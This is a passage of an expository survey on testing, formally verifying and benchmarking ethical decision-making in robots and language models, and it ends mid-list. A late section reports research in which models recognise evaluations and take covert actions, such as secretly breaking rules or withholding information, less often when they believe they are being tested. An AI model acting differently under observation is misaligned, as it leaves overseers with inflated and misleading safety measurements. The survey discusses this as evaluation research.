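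A computer can also generate the tests. *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making* (Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues, 2023) is an initial proposal for a framework that generates test cases, checks whether the agent conforms to an ethical model, and adapts that model to examples from stakeholders. Testers fill in the framework's templates, which formalise the main ethical theories. The ethical model provides a standard of success, which a collection of dilemmas alone lacks. If the model is wrong, however, the tests will wrongly pass some agents and wrongly fail others.

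*Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a way to test these systems without a correct answer for each case. The tester changes one attribute of a driving scenario and checks whether a required relation holds between the car's behaviour before and after the change. One sample scenario contains a male and a female pedestrian, and a relation might require that swapping them does not change whether the car brakes. This can expose unequal treatment, but a car that brakes for neither pedestrian would pass.

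Generating tests automatically does not make exhaustive testing possible. An industry interviewee in *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers covering every case too expensive and impractical, and would concentrate on the worst scenarios. *SEED-SET*, which uses stakeholders' preferences to select scenarios, reports generating up to twice as many optimal test cases as the methods it was compared with, and covering 1.25 times as much of the space of possible scenarios.

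Searching for bad cases is a good way to find faults, but the 3/*n* calculation does not apply to the results because it assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. Ten failures in 100 deliberately difficult scenarios do not imply a 10% failure rate in service. Estimating the rate in service requires a separate random sample of realistic situations.

A generator is also limited to the features its designers let it vary. One that could change only the speed and starting position of a single stand-in could have run the e-puck experiment thousands of times without adding the second stand-in that made the rescuer dither.

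## Formal verification of explicit ethical rules

A model checker searches every run that a model of the system allows, whereas an experiment tests only a sample of runs. Researchers can often complete this search for a system with explicit ethical rules, because the rules respond to a small number of symbols, such as "the human is in danger", rather than to raw camera images. How much the result covers depends on what the researchers let vary in the model.

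### How a model checker works

Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a set of lecture slides, uses the example of an agent with two rules. If it believes there is an obstacle, it stops, and if it believes there is a path, it follows the path. The property to prove is that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle:

□(B *obstacle* → ◇*stop*)

where B means "the agent believes that". In outline, a model checker works as follows:

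1. It runs the program until something outside the program's control can vary. Here that is what the agent perceives, and there are four possibilities: an obstacle, a path, both or neither.
2. It picks one possibility, runs the program to the next such point, and records the state it has reached, including the agent's beliefs and intentions.
3. If the property has failed along the way, it stops and prints the steps that led there as a counterexample.
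4. Otherwise it goes back and tries a possibility it has not yet explored. It skips any state it has already recorded, so the search can end even if the program itself runs for ever.
5. When nothing is left to explore, the property holds in every execution.

The case with both an obstacle and a path is most likely to cause trouble, because both rules apply and the agent's behaviour depends on which one the program tries first. Testing an obstacle alone and then a path alone would not reveal that order.

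In ordinary model checking, somebody writes a model of the program by hand in the checker's own language, and the model may differ from the program. The checker AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) avoids this step. It extends Java PathFinder, a modified Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier point in an execution and take another branch. AJPF therefore explores the executions of the agent program itself, and its specifications can mention the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. However, everything in the search, including the agent's surroundings, must exist as Java code.

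### The consequence engine in isolation

Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to check the consequence engine from the e-puck trials. The original was a Python program that combined several weighted scores, so they wrote a new engine in Java that was closer to the design on paper. It has an order of precedence among types of actor, with humans before robots, and a number for the severity of each outcome. It first predicts the outcomes of every available action. For the humans, it adds up the severities under each action and keeps the actions with the lowest total. It then filters the remaining actions in the same way for the robot. If *s*(*h*, *a*) is the total severity for actor *h* under action *a*, each filter keeps

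{*a* ∈ *A* : *s*(*h*, *a*) ≤ *s*(*h*, *a*′) for every *a*′ ∈ *A*}

where *A* is the set of actions that have survived so far.

To check the engine in isolation, Dennis and colleagues removed the robot, the hole and the simulator. They gave the engine four abstract actions, *a*₁ to *a*₄, and assigned each a random subset of four outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the human has a collision, or the robot has a collision. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible subsets for each action, and AJPF explored all 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations for the four actions.

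The main property they proved, written for *a*₁, was

□(*sel*(*a*₁) ∧ *fall*(*a*₁) → *fall*(*a*₂) ∧ *fall*(*a*₃) ∧ *fall*(*a*₄))

Here *sel*(*a*) means that the engine believes it has selected *a*, and *fall*(*a*) means that it believes the human would fall if *a* were carried out. In words, if the engine selects an action that lets the human fall, then every alternative lets the human fall too. Dennis and colleagues also proved that if the selected action puts the robot in the hole, then each alternative puts the robot or the human in the hole, or makes the human collide with something.

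The main property should hold because, with the scores from the original design, an action under which the human falls has a total of at least 10 for the human, and any other action has at most 4. An action that leads to a fall can therefore pass the first filter only if every action leads to one. The search adds assurance that no coding mistake breaks this argument. It would also expose badly chosen scores. If a collision scored 12, the engine would sometimes prefer a fall to a collision, and AJPF would print an example.

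The property applies to one decision at a time, so it does not rule out the dithering seen in the e-puck trials. Dennis and colleagues also point out that their engine cannot detect when an acceptable move now may leave only unethical moves later.

### The same engine on a grid

Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine together with a simple environment, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot and two humans began along one edge. The robot could move any distance in a single step, while each human either stayed still or moved towards the hole, with equal probability. AJPF needs a finite number of states, so it could not have searched the continuous space of the real arena.

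Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to prove that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because in some executions a human does fall in. The robot travels in straight lines, so it would fall in itself if it tried to reach a human on the other side of the hole.

They therefore proved, for each human, that if the robot believes the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen. To state this property, they had to add two facts for the robot to perceive, "in danger" and "safe path", that did not affect its behaviour.

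Dennis and colleagues had not necessarily expected the property to hold for both humans, because a robot with two people to save should sometimes have to abandon one. It held because of an accident in the set-up. The robot always moved first to the same far corner, and from there the hole blocked its path to human 2 whenever both humans were in danger. The condition was then false for human 2, so the property was trivially true. A robot that chose at random between equally good first moves would have produced a different result.

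They then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Their paper reports that human 1 never falls and that human 2 falls with probability 0.71875. The second figure is probably the probability that human 2 does not fall. The development log of the Verifiable Autonomy project (2014) contains the query, which was for the probability that human 2 is *never* in the hole. PRISM returned 0.71875, which leaves a probability of 0.28125 that human 2 falls.

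If the log is right, both humans stay out of the hole in about 72% of executions, and at least one always does. In the physical trials, the rescuer saved both stand-ins in 3 of 33 runs and neither in 14. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the model's crude environment, in which the robot can reach any square in one step. The humans on the grid also moved at random, whereas the stand-ins in the arena drove steadily towards the hole. Dithering, the main cause of failure in the arena, is almost harmless in the model because a robot that can cross the grid in one step loses little time when it reverses its decision.

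PRISM was more useful for comparing two versions of the engine on the same grid. According to the log of the Verifiable Autonomy project, an early version judged each action by the worst outcome for any human, so if one human was going to fall whatever the robot did, it did not favour saving the other. PRISM gave a probability of 0.125 that human 1 would fall and 0.0625 that both would. Dennis then changed the engine to add up the outcomes for all humans, and both probabilities dropped to zero. PRISM needed only milliseconds for each query because the revised model had 58 states. An experimenter would need 47 runs of the early version for a 95% chance of seeing both humans fall at least once.

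### Ranked principles for an uncrewed aircraft

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, verified a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent that uses a ranking of ethical principles to choose between plans. Their main application was an uncrewed aircraft. The agent's ordinary plans follow the Rules of the Air, which pilots must obey, and it starts ethical reasoning only if it has no such plan or the ones it has tried have failed. A separate planner then proposes new plans and labels each with the principles it might violate. In the general ranking, harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property.

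*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, the conference paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues that preceded the article, describes the method in detail. The agent prefers the plan whose worst violation is less serious. If the worst violations are equally serious, it compares the number of violations at that level and then the less serious ones. In one scenario, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off, and the planner produces three routes.

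| Route | What it puts at risk (higher rank = worse) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft (1), runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Own aircraft (1), a member of staff (3) |
| Continue | A crewed aircraft crossing ahead (4) |

The agent turns left. It would do so no matter how small the danger to the member of staff was, because the ranking depends only on whether a plan puts a principle at risk, not on the probability or extent of the harm.

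In the scenario that Dennis and colleagues verified, an intruder aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a turn to the right, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three options. Turning left breaks one of these rules. Returning to base risks a collision with another aircraft. An emergency landing carries the same risk, and could also mean hitting objects on the ground and breaking the rule on minimum height. AJPF let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment, so each plan could succeed or fail.

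Dennis and colleagues proved four properties, one for each principle at stake. Each has the form

□(B *violates*(φ) → B *others-violate*(*L*))

where *L* is a list containing φ and principles at least as serious. If the current plan violates φ, then every plan the agent has not yet tried violates something in *L*. Each proof took between 21 and 25 seconds on a desktop computer and covered 54 states. These figures belong to the conference paper's prototype, and Dennis and colleagues left open how the method would scale.

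The four properties do not quite guarantee that the agent always picks the most ethical plan. For example, if the left turn has failed, all four still hold for an agent that tries the emergency landing before the return to base, because both plans risk hitting another aircraft. But the landing also violates two other principles. The conference paper mentions that more properties of the same kind can close such gaps. The 2016 article claims that the agent does choose the most ethical plan, but only "to the best of its beliefs".

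Dennis's slides describe three ways the researchers set up the search in the aircraft case. The setups differ in how much AJPF could vary and in what a successful search establishes.

| What stayed fixed | What AJPF varied | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ranking of principles | Every combination of violations by unnamed plans | The agent picks the least unethical plan |
| The plans and their consequences | Which plans were available | The aircraft lands on a road only if it has no field to land in |
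| The plans and their consequences | Whether each plan succeeded | The agent picks the least unethical plan |

The proof that uses unnamed plans is the broadest result about the decision program, because it does not depend on what the plans are. The search over available landing sites covers only a few situations, but a person with no training in logic can judge whether the aircraft's choices are sensible.

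### Theorem proving and the doctrine of double effect

A theorem prover does not list states. It starts from axioms, which are statements taken as true, and derives the property from them by rules of inference. It can therefore deal with unlimited time or an unlimited number of objects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, applied this method to the principle that had kept Dennis and Fisher's smart home from evacuating. They wrote the doctrine in a logic with operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. In their version, an action is permissible if it meets these conditions:

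- **F₁**: the action is not forbidden.
- **F₂**: its total benefit minus its total harm exceeds a threshold γ.
- **F₃**: the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad effect.
- **F₄**: no bad effect is a means to a good effect.

F₄ needs a definition of "means", so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord delete every axiom that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect and check whether the good effect still follows. If it doesn't, the bad effect was a means to the good one; otherwise, it was only a side effect.

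They tested this on two versions of the trolley problem, each with two people on the main track. In one version, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can push the third person in front of the trolley, which stops the trolley and kills that person. Switching still saves the two people if the third person is deleted from the scenario, so the death is a side effect, whereas in the pushing version nothing would then stop the trolley, so the death is a means. The prover found that switching satisfies F₄ and pushing does not. The two actions did not differ on the other conditions.

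The problems needed only 39 and 38 axioms. Simulating each version took about one second, and checking F₄ took 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 seconds for the push.

The proof omits a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have to act at all. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider it part of the doctrine but postponed it because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances. Their formalisation also cannot represent uncertainty, so the trolley's path and victims are known in advance.

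Another difficulty is that their logic builds on first-order logic, which is undecidable, so no procedure can determine in every case whether a statement follows from the axioms. If a prover finds a proof, the statement follows, but if no proof exists, the prover may search forever. This matters especially for F₁ and part of F₃, which require that certain statements *cannot* be proved, for example that the agent intends a death. The search finishes in a small trolley problem, but in a larger one, failing to find a proof that the agent intends a death would not always show that no proof exists.

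The doctrine also limits which systems can be verified, because a verifier needs access to a system's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, and their visible behaviour is identical, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do it, so its action fails F₃. If a system reveals only its inputs and outputs, the verifier could at most ask what it intends and rely on an honest answer.

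Theorem provers can also help researchers choose a logic. Formal treatments of obligation have well-known paradoxes, and a logic that avoids one may not suit a particular ethical theory. In *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) present LogiKEy, a framework that translates such logics into a single, very expressive one for which good provers already exist. A researcher can then change the logic, the ethical theory or the example and run the same tools again. The expressive logic is undecidable too, but Benzmüller and colleagues report that this was often not a problem in their case studies, one of which concerned European data-protection law.

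Some systems use a prover or a model checker to make the ethical decision itself. Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, consider such decisions correct because of the reasoning process, at least for simple problems, but add that researchers may still need to verify some "sanity" properties. For example, the smart home reasoned correctly from its principle but would have left people in a burning house.

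### What to prove when nobody agrees on the answer

To prove that a system always does the right thing, a verifier needs a specification of the right thing. For many dilemmas nobody can write one, because people disagree about what the right thing is. Dennis and Fisher note that small changes in how a trolley problem is presented greatly change people's judgments. They identify two kinds of property that a verifier can check without a solution to the dilemma.

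Some properties concern whether the program implements its chosen theory correctly. Many theories rank the options, so the verifier can try to prove that the system always selects the least bad option according to that ranking. The consequence engine's main property is of this kind. The proof doesn't depend on whether the ranking is right, so someone who rejects the ranking can still accept the proof, and an aircraft that ranked property above people could pass verification.

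Other properties test the ranking on particular scenarios. The verifier picks a situation in which people do agree on the correct action, states that action and checks that the system selects it. In Dennis and Fisher's example, an aircraft must make an emergency landing and may have up to four sites available: a field with power lines, a field with people in it, an empty road and an empty field. AJPF checked every combination of available sites to confirm, among other things, that the aircraft uses the road only if it cannot use the empty field. An aircraft that ranked property above people would fail a scenario where it had to choose between the road and the field with people. Dennis's slides add checks for safety concerns and legal limits that should override everything else.

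People who disagree about diverting a trolley from five workers to one would presumably agree that it should go to an empty track if there is one. A verifier can prove that a system controlling the trolley follows this rule in every arrangement of the tracks. The system could pass this test whichever way it resolves the original dilemma.

These properties could apply to a system that learns if it stores what it has learned as explicit rules or rankings. Dennis and Fisher imagine a machine that adapts to its user's values, rechecks itself against standard scenarios after each change, and raises an alert if the new preferences conflict with ordinary ethics. They write that formal verification may currently be beyond researchers' abilities for systems that learn without producing such rules, and suggest that the same properties could guide testing of those systems.

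### Do proofs apply to machines or only to models?

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification in general cannot guarantee what a machine will do. He reasoned that a proof connects one formal object to another, such as a program's text to a specification, whereas a running computer is a physical object, and only observation can show whether it behaves as the text prescribes.

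AJPF answers part of this objection because it searches the executions of a real program, so nobody has to trust a separate hand-written model of that program. But its users still have to assume that the processor works, that the checker has no faults and, more importantly for a robot, that the modelled surroundings resemble the real ones. The grid results support Fetzer on this last point, because a correct calculation about the grid poorly predicted what happened in the arena.

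Researchers in agent verification mostly reply by making a narrower claim. In a talk at a 2015 workshop, Fisher said that verifying a rational agent shows "what it tries to do and why it decided to try", not what the whole system does. The properties of the consequence engine and the aircraft therefore have the form "if the agent believes certain things about its options, it chooses in a certain way". A proof can establish such a property because it is a claim about a program.

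The reply accepts Fetzer's conclusion about the physical machine, but a proof about the robot's beliefs is still useful for ethics. People judge a lifeguard who fails to see a swimmer differently from one who sees the swimmer and does nothing, and such a proof can rule out the second kind of failure in a robot. An experiment has trouble ruling it out, because a robot that blocks someone's way to a hole might have been heading in that direction anyway. The proof also narrows the search for faults. If a robot with a verified decision program lets someone fall, investigators can concentrate on its sensors, predictions and motors.

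Properties about beliefs are weak because an ignorant agent can easily satisfy them, as the medicine robot does when its sensor wrongly registers a dose as taken. If a faulty simulator never predicts a fall, the consequence engine's main property holds in every situation, even when people fall into the hole. The reply is therefore adequate if the question is whether the robot has the right priorities. Deciding whether it is safe to walk near the robot also requires evidence that its beliefs are usually true, which has to come from observation.

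### What formal verification costs

The main computational burden comes from state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states as a model gains detail. According to the development log of the Verifiable Autonomy project, one property of the isolated consequence engine took almost two hours to check, a rate of about nine of the 65,536 combinations per second. This is far faster than any physical trial, but a fifth action would multiply the number of combinations by 16, to just over a million. If the time grew in proportion, the check would take about 32 hours. The e-puck's engine evaluated about 30 destinations, and 30 actions would give 16³⁰ combinations, or roughly 10³⁶, which no computer could search one by one.

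A general proof would avoid this. The short argument from the scores of 10 and 4 works for any number of actions, and a theorem prover could in principle confirm it for every number at once. But the proof would cover only the filtering rule, and someone would still have to show that the Java program implements that rule.

Another drawback is that the system may have to be rewritten. Dennis and colleagues had to build the consequence engine, the robot and the grid in Java. They also had to give the engine beliefs that it did not need for its decisions, so that specifications could refer to them. They produced the prototype in less than a week, but they were experts in the tool. According to the conference paper on the aircraft, adding beliefs purely for verification is undesirable because they could affect how the program runs. A rewrite also weakens the result, since a proof about the Java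 engine does not apply to the Python engine that drove the e-pucks. Bremner and colleagues later avoided this problem by connecting a verified agent to a physical robot. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* says that model checking works for these systems only if their developers design them with verification in mind.

The expertise required depends on the task. Benzmüller and colleagues believe that newcomers can start by copying examples from LogiKEy's library, and they cite successful student projects from bachelor's to doctoral level. Changing the underlying logic takes considerably more knowledge. Existing provers may also be inadequate. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, argue that logics for ethical theories have different requirements from the logics computer scientists use to reason about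 time, and that automating them requires new methods.

None of this work protects against a mistake in the specification. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* distinguishes errors in programming a set of rules from errors in expressing people's values as rules. It also warns that the rules soon become complicated. One fairly simple care robot by the Andersons and a colleague divides its possible choices into 13 regions, each with its own combination of ethical features.

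Even short formulas are easy to get wrong. In the paper on the consequence engine, the first bracket of the conditional property closes too early. Read literally, the formula applies only if the human is in danger at *every* moment. The robot never believes at the start that the human is in danger, so the formula would be true of any robot, including one that ignored the humans. The accompanying text makes the intended meaning reasonably clear, and the mistake may appear only in the printed version.

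The conference paper on the aircraft contains a more alarming example. Its program listing for the brake failure reverses the four ranks given in the text, so hitting a crewed aircraft becomes the least serious violation and damaging the uncrewed one the most serious. The paper reports that the agent turned left, so the program that ran presumably had the right numbers. With the printed numbers, the agent would have continued towards the crewed aircraft, and AJPF could still have proved that it always chose the least unethical plan according to its policy. A single run of the scenario would have exposed the mistake.

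## Comparing a system's judgments with people's

Under a descriptive criterion, a system does well if it judges as people do. Nobody can work out from a formula what people will say about a lie told to spare a friend's feelings, so researchers have to ask them and count how often the system gives the same answer. They are estimating the agreement rate

*A* = P(*f*(*x*) = *h*(*x*))

where *x* is a situation picked at random from some collection, *f*(*x*) is the system's judgment and *h*(*x*) is the judgment of the people who serve as the standard. A proof can establish facts about *f*, which is a program. But *h* is a fact about people, and someone has to collect it. The result depends on which situations are in the collection and on whose judgments count as *h*.

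Disagreement among people limits how high *A* can be. If 70% of people think an act is wrong and 30% think it acceptable, a system that gives a single answer can agree with at most 70% of them. To handle this disagreement, researchers usually take the majority's answer as *h*, leave out situations that divide people, or do both.

### Ethicists as the standard

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe a program that learns an ethical principle from cases that ethicists have decided. The principle is a list of clauses, and one action is preferable to another if any clause is true of the pair. The program starts with a principle that endorses every choice. It then tightens the clauses until they endorse no choice the ethicists rejected, and adds a clause whenever the tightening would exclude a choice they made.

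In one domain, a car has to decide whether to take control from its driver. Six cases produced a principle with five clauses. Under one clause, an action is preferable if it keeps better to the speed limit and is at most slightly worse at preventing harm to people. The car therefore takes over from a driver who is speeding for no apparent reason, but not from one who is rushing a passenger to hospital.

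Anderson and Anderson evaluated the program with an "ethical Turing test". In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers. In this variant, ethicists and the machine answer the same questions about dilemmas, and the machine passes if "a significant number" of its answers match theirs. Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about reminders to take medicine, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and the car. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) agreed with the program's.

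One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program on every question. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. The program had already learned from the cases in about 60% of the questions, and it reproduces the decisions in those cases by design. Only the other 11 of the 28 questions tested whether the principle extends to new cases.

Anderson and Anderson stress that the majority never went against the program. Ethicists disagreed with it 17 times across 11 dilemmas, at most twice on any one, so six dilemmas had two dissenters and five had one. The project's ethicist never dissented, so on the six dilemmas with two dissenters, the four outside ethicists were evenly split and the project's ethicist made the majority.

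Anderson and Anderson expect that the result would improve if the questions were reworded to bring out the ethical features more clearly. Rewording would be reasonable if the ethicists had misread some questions, but it would also make the questions more like the program's own description of each case, a list of features with numerical values. A robot in a care home would have to work out those features for itself, which the test does not cover.

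Anderson and Anderson also argue that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. If designers follow that advice, agreement on settled cases is the right thing to measure. The most contested domain in the test was deciding whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment, and the Andersons consider this an unlikely job for a machine.

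### The public as the standard

A neural network needs many thousands of examples, far more than a 28-question test answered by five ethicists can provide. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples covering justice, duties, virtues, wellbeing and commonsense morality. One item on duties asks whether a teacher's role includes giving students feedback, cooking them dinner or letting them cheat.

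Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote most of the examples after passing a qualification test. Other workers then relabelled them, and Hendrycks and colleagues discarded examples with low agreement. Longer stories came from a Reddit forum whose users vote on whether the person telling the story was in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues kept a story only if at least 100 people had voted and at least 95% of them agreed. They also avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing.

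The commonsense section of ETHICS is described as a test of what *should be*, and Zhong and colleagues accordingly list ETHICS under both the normative and the descriptive criterion. But the labels are the judgments of workers and Reddit users, so a high score is direct evidence only that a system agrees with them.

In three of the five sections, a model gets credit only if it answers every question in a related group correctly. Guessing the answers to a group of four yes-or-no questions succeeds about 6% of the time, or (½)⁴. The best model at the time, ALBERT-xxlarge, scored 59.9% on justice. If its errors were independent, that corresponds to about 88% on single questions, since 0.88⁴ ≈ 0.60.

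Hendrycks and colleagues also made a harder test set by filtering out examples that models could answer from superficial cues in the wording. ALBERT-xxlarge's average across the sections fell from 71.0% to 47.9%. A smaller model, BERT-base, fell from 86.5% to 48.7% on commonsense morality, slightly worse than guessing. Filtering this way selects examples that models tend to get wrong, so the selection itself accounts for some of the fall. Even so, part of the agreement on the ordinary test probably came from wording alone.

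Delphi, the moral question-answering model mentioned at the start, was trained on much more data. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) combined existing datasets into a collection of 1.7 million judgments and trained a language model with 11 billion parameters on it. On examples held back from training, Delphi's judgments matched the collection's labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model from OpenAI. The comparison favoured Delphi, which had trained on well over a million judgments from the same sources, whereas GPT-3 was given at most 30 examples in its prompt.

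Zhong and colleagues report that Delphi's developers also scored it on ETHICS and compared its judgments with those of Mechanical Turk workers. Delphi's training data included thousands of short scenarios from the commonsense section of ETHICS, so ETHICS was not an entirely independent test. The test scenarios were different from the training scenarios but of the same kind.

### Language models since Delphi

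General-purpose chatbots now answer moral questions without special training like Delphi's, and researchers have since moved on to harder comparisons. PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* describes a survey in which 286 US adults compared ten pairs of written explanations of why an act was right or wrong. In each pair, a person had written one explanation and GPT-4 the other. Most participants preferred the AI's answers, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Ethics Surpass Human Judgment in New Moral Turing Test* (2024). Fluent writing could have produced some of that preference, so it is better evidence about the quality of the explanations than about moral judgment.

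Newer benchmarks extend ETHICS to other languages. *JETHICS* (2025) contains about 78,000 Japanese examples in the same five areas and, like ETHICS, excludes examples on which labellers disagreed. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, averaged only about 0.7 out of 1, and the best Japanese model about 0.5. A high score on the English dataset would therefore have been a poor guide to performance in Japanese.

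A model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and a benchmark that scores only verdicts cannot detect this. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore grades the reasoning as well, so a model can lose marks even if its recommendation is acceptable. The benchmark contains 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria that experts wrote for what a good answer should include or avoid, such as identifying who is affected or weighing a particular trade-off. Chiu and colleagues found that results on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks did not predict how well a model met these criteria.

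The experts' criteria are still human judgments, but they concern reasoning instead of verdicts. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer, so a good explanation doesn't prove that the model would decide the next case the same way. Both benchmarks date from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher on them, but the limits of an average apply to newer models as much as to Delphi.

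### What an average hides

Suppose two systems advise care workers, and researchers compare each system's judgments with those of an expert panel on 1,000 cases. In 50 of the cases, a patient refuses emergency treatment.

| Cases | Number | System A agrees | System B agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950 | 912 (96%) | 874 (92%) |
| Patient refuses emergency treatment | 50 | 10 (20%) | 45 (90%) |
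| All | 1,000 | 922 (92.2%) | 919 (91.9%) |

System A has the higher average but gives the wrong advice in four out of five emergencies. Adding more cases in the same proportions would make the averages more precise but would not reveal the problem. To reveal it, researchers would have to report the emergencies separately, which means they would first have to think of emergencies as a category.

An average can hide a minority's views in a similar way. If 80% of the public belong to one group and 20% to another, the two groups might give different answers to 30 questions out of 100. A system that always sides with the larger group would then score 100% if the majority's answer is the label, but it would agree with the smaller group on only 70 questions. If researchers discard the 30 contested questions, as ETHICS and JETHICS did with theirs, the system agrees with both groups on all 70 that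 remain, but its users will still ask the discarded ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that annotators in India agreed with 93.9% of the labels in the commonsense test, which suggests some cultural difference even on questions chosen to be uncontroversial. They also used about 1,000 contentious stories to test whether models were less confident when people disagreed. In random pairs of one contentious and one clear-cut story, the three models were less confident about the contentious one 56%, 58% and 69% of the time. Guessing would score 50% and a perfect detector 100%. The models' confidence therefore gave little warning of questions on which users might disagree.

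### Whether agreement makes an answer right

Talat and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object to treating Delphi's accuracy as evidence of moral competence. They accept that a well-trained model could roughly reproduce the results of a poll of the people who supplied its data. But they would not expect it to do more than mimic those people, so it would share any prejudice common among them. According to a summary by Zhong and colleagues, Talat and colleagues also argue that nobody has established what a representative sample of moral situations would be, and that automating moral judgments discourages people from debating them.

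Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is a descriptive model. They do not endorse the judgments in its data, and say that conclusions about how people or machines *ought* to act would need further argument. They chose to have Delphi learn from examples partly because society has not agreed on general moral principles, and they think scientists should not impose their own. They accept that crowd workers share prejudices, and expect that an ideal system would need explicit principles of justice to correct those prejudices.

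This reply concedes the main point, that matching people's answers does not make an answer right. It is a good defence of the measurement, since 92.8% can be an accurate report of agreement whether or not the labels are morally right. It is less convincing as a defence of how people use the model. Some of Delphi's developers later took part in a project that used it to steer learning agents in text-based games towards social norms. Using a prediction of what people would say as a rule for what an agent should do needs further argument.

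Besides describing people's judgments, the data reflect a decision about what the system should say. To reduce racism and sexism in Delphi's answers, Jiang and colleagues included a collection of offensive online posts and labelled the act of posting them as bad. Many people would support that choice, but a high score partly measures conformity with it.

Agreement can still be some evidence that an answer is right, if the people consulted are more reliable than chance and make different mistakes. Jiang and colleagues take their method from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's considered judgments to filter out individual quirks. This fails when most people share a bias, and consulting more people does not help. Rawls later held that general principles must sometimes overrule widely held beliefs.

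### Changes of wording, and models that recognise a test

Even a score based on good labels is useful only if the system behaves in use as it did in the test. It may not, for example because harmless changes of wording can alter its answers. Delphi's developers advertised its sensitivity to context. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as acceptable, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Members of the public soon found they could also get the answer they wanted by rephrasing their input.

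Hendrycks and colleagues found the same weakness in a model they trained to rate how pleasant a situation is. It gave "My cup is half full" a score of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" a score of −1.7. It also rated winning $100,000 above winning $101,000. Evaluators can recognise these as mistakes without a survey, so checks of this kind can supplement a comparison with people's judgments.

The problem persists in larger models. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares how several chatbots and a sample of US adults responded to moral dilemmas. Most of the chatbots leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question changed from whether to do something to whether to refrain from it. A benchmark that includes only one form of each question would miss this contradiction.

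A system may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from evaluations and real use, and asked which were which. The best model scored 83% and a human comparison group 92% on the measure that Hendrycks and colleagues used for contentious stories, where guessing scores 50%.

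Recognising a test matters because it can change how a model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, less often when they believed they were being evaluated. The study did not test everyday moral judgment, but the same effect could inflate a score on a moral benchmark.

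For example, suppose a model gives harmful advice in 10% of the cases it takes to be real and in none that it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of the test cases, the researchers will observe harmful advice in 2% of them. Users will get it five times as often, because the model takes their requests to be real. Running more of the same tests would only make the researchers more confident in the 2% figure. To measure the rate for users, they would need test cases that the model cannot tell from ordinary use, or a sample of its real conversations.

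A robot that follows written rules does not have this problem unless someone writes a rule for recognising tests, and a verifier could find such a rule in the program. A language model has no readable rule to find.

### Why proofs are rare here

A proof would avoid the difficulties of sampling, but it needs a specification. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* observes that no model of ethical decision-making is universally accepted and that the main moral theories often give different answers to the same dilemma. A verifier could pick one theory, but *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) points out that this choice is itself a decision about which values to promote, and that it can marginalise the others. Picking one theory would also replace the descriptive criterion with a normative one.

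A specification could be a list of people's answers to particular questions. Checking the system against the list means running it on each question, as a benchmark does. To extend the result to questions nobody has asked, the verifier would need a general rule for what people would say. If such a rule existed, there would be little reason to train a network to predict their answers.

The way a system decides also affects how easily it can be checked. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) write in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* that systems that reason with symbols are usually easier to verify, but learned systems usually scale better to complex tasks. GenEth learns from people but stores what it learns as readable clauses, so people can examine them for faults that a comparison with ethicists would miss.

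The principle for the car has such a fault. Two of its five clauses are:

- Prefer an action that is better at staying in lane.
- Prefer an action that is better at preventing imminent harm to a person.

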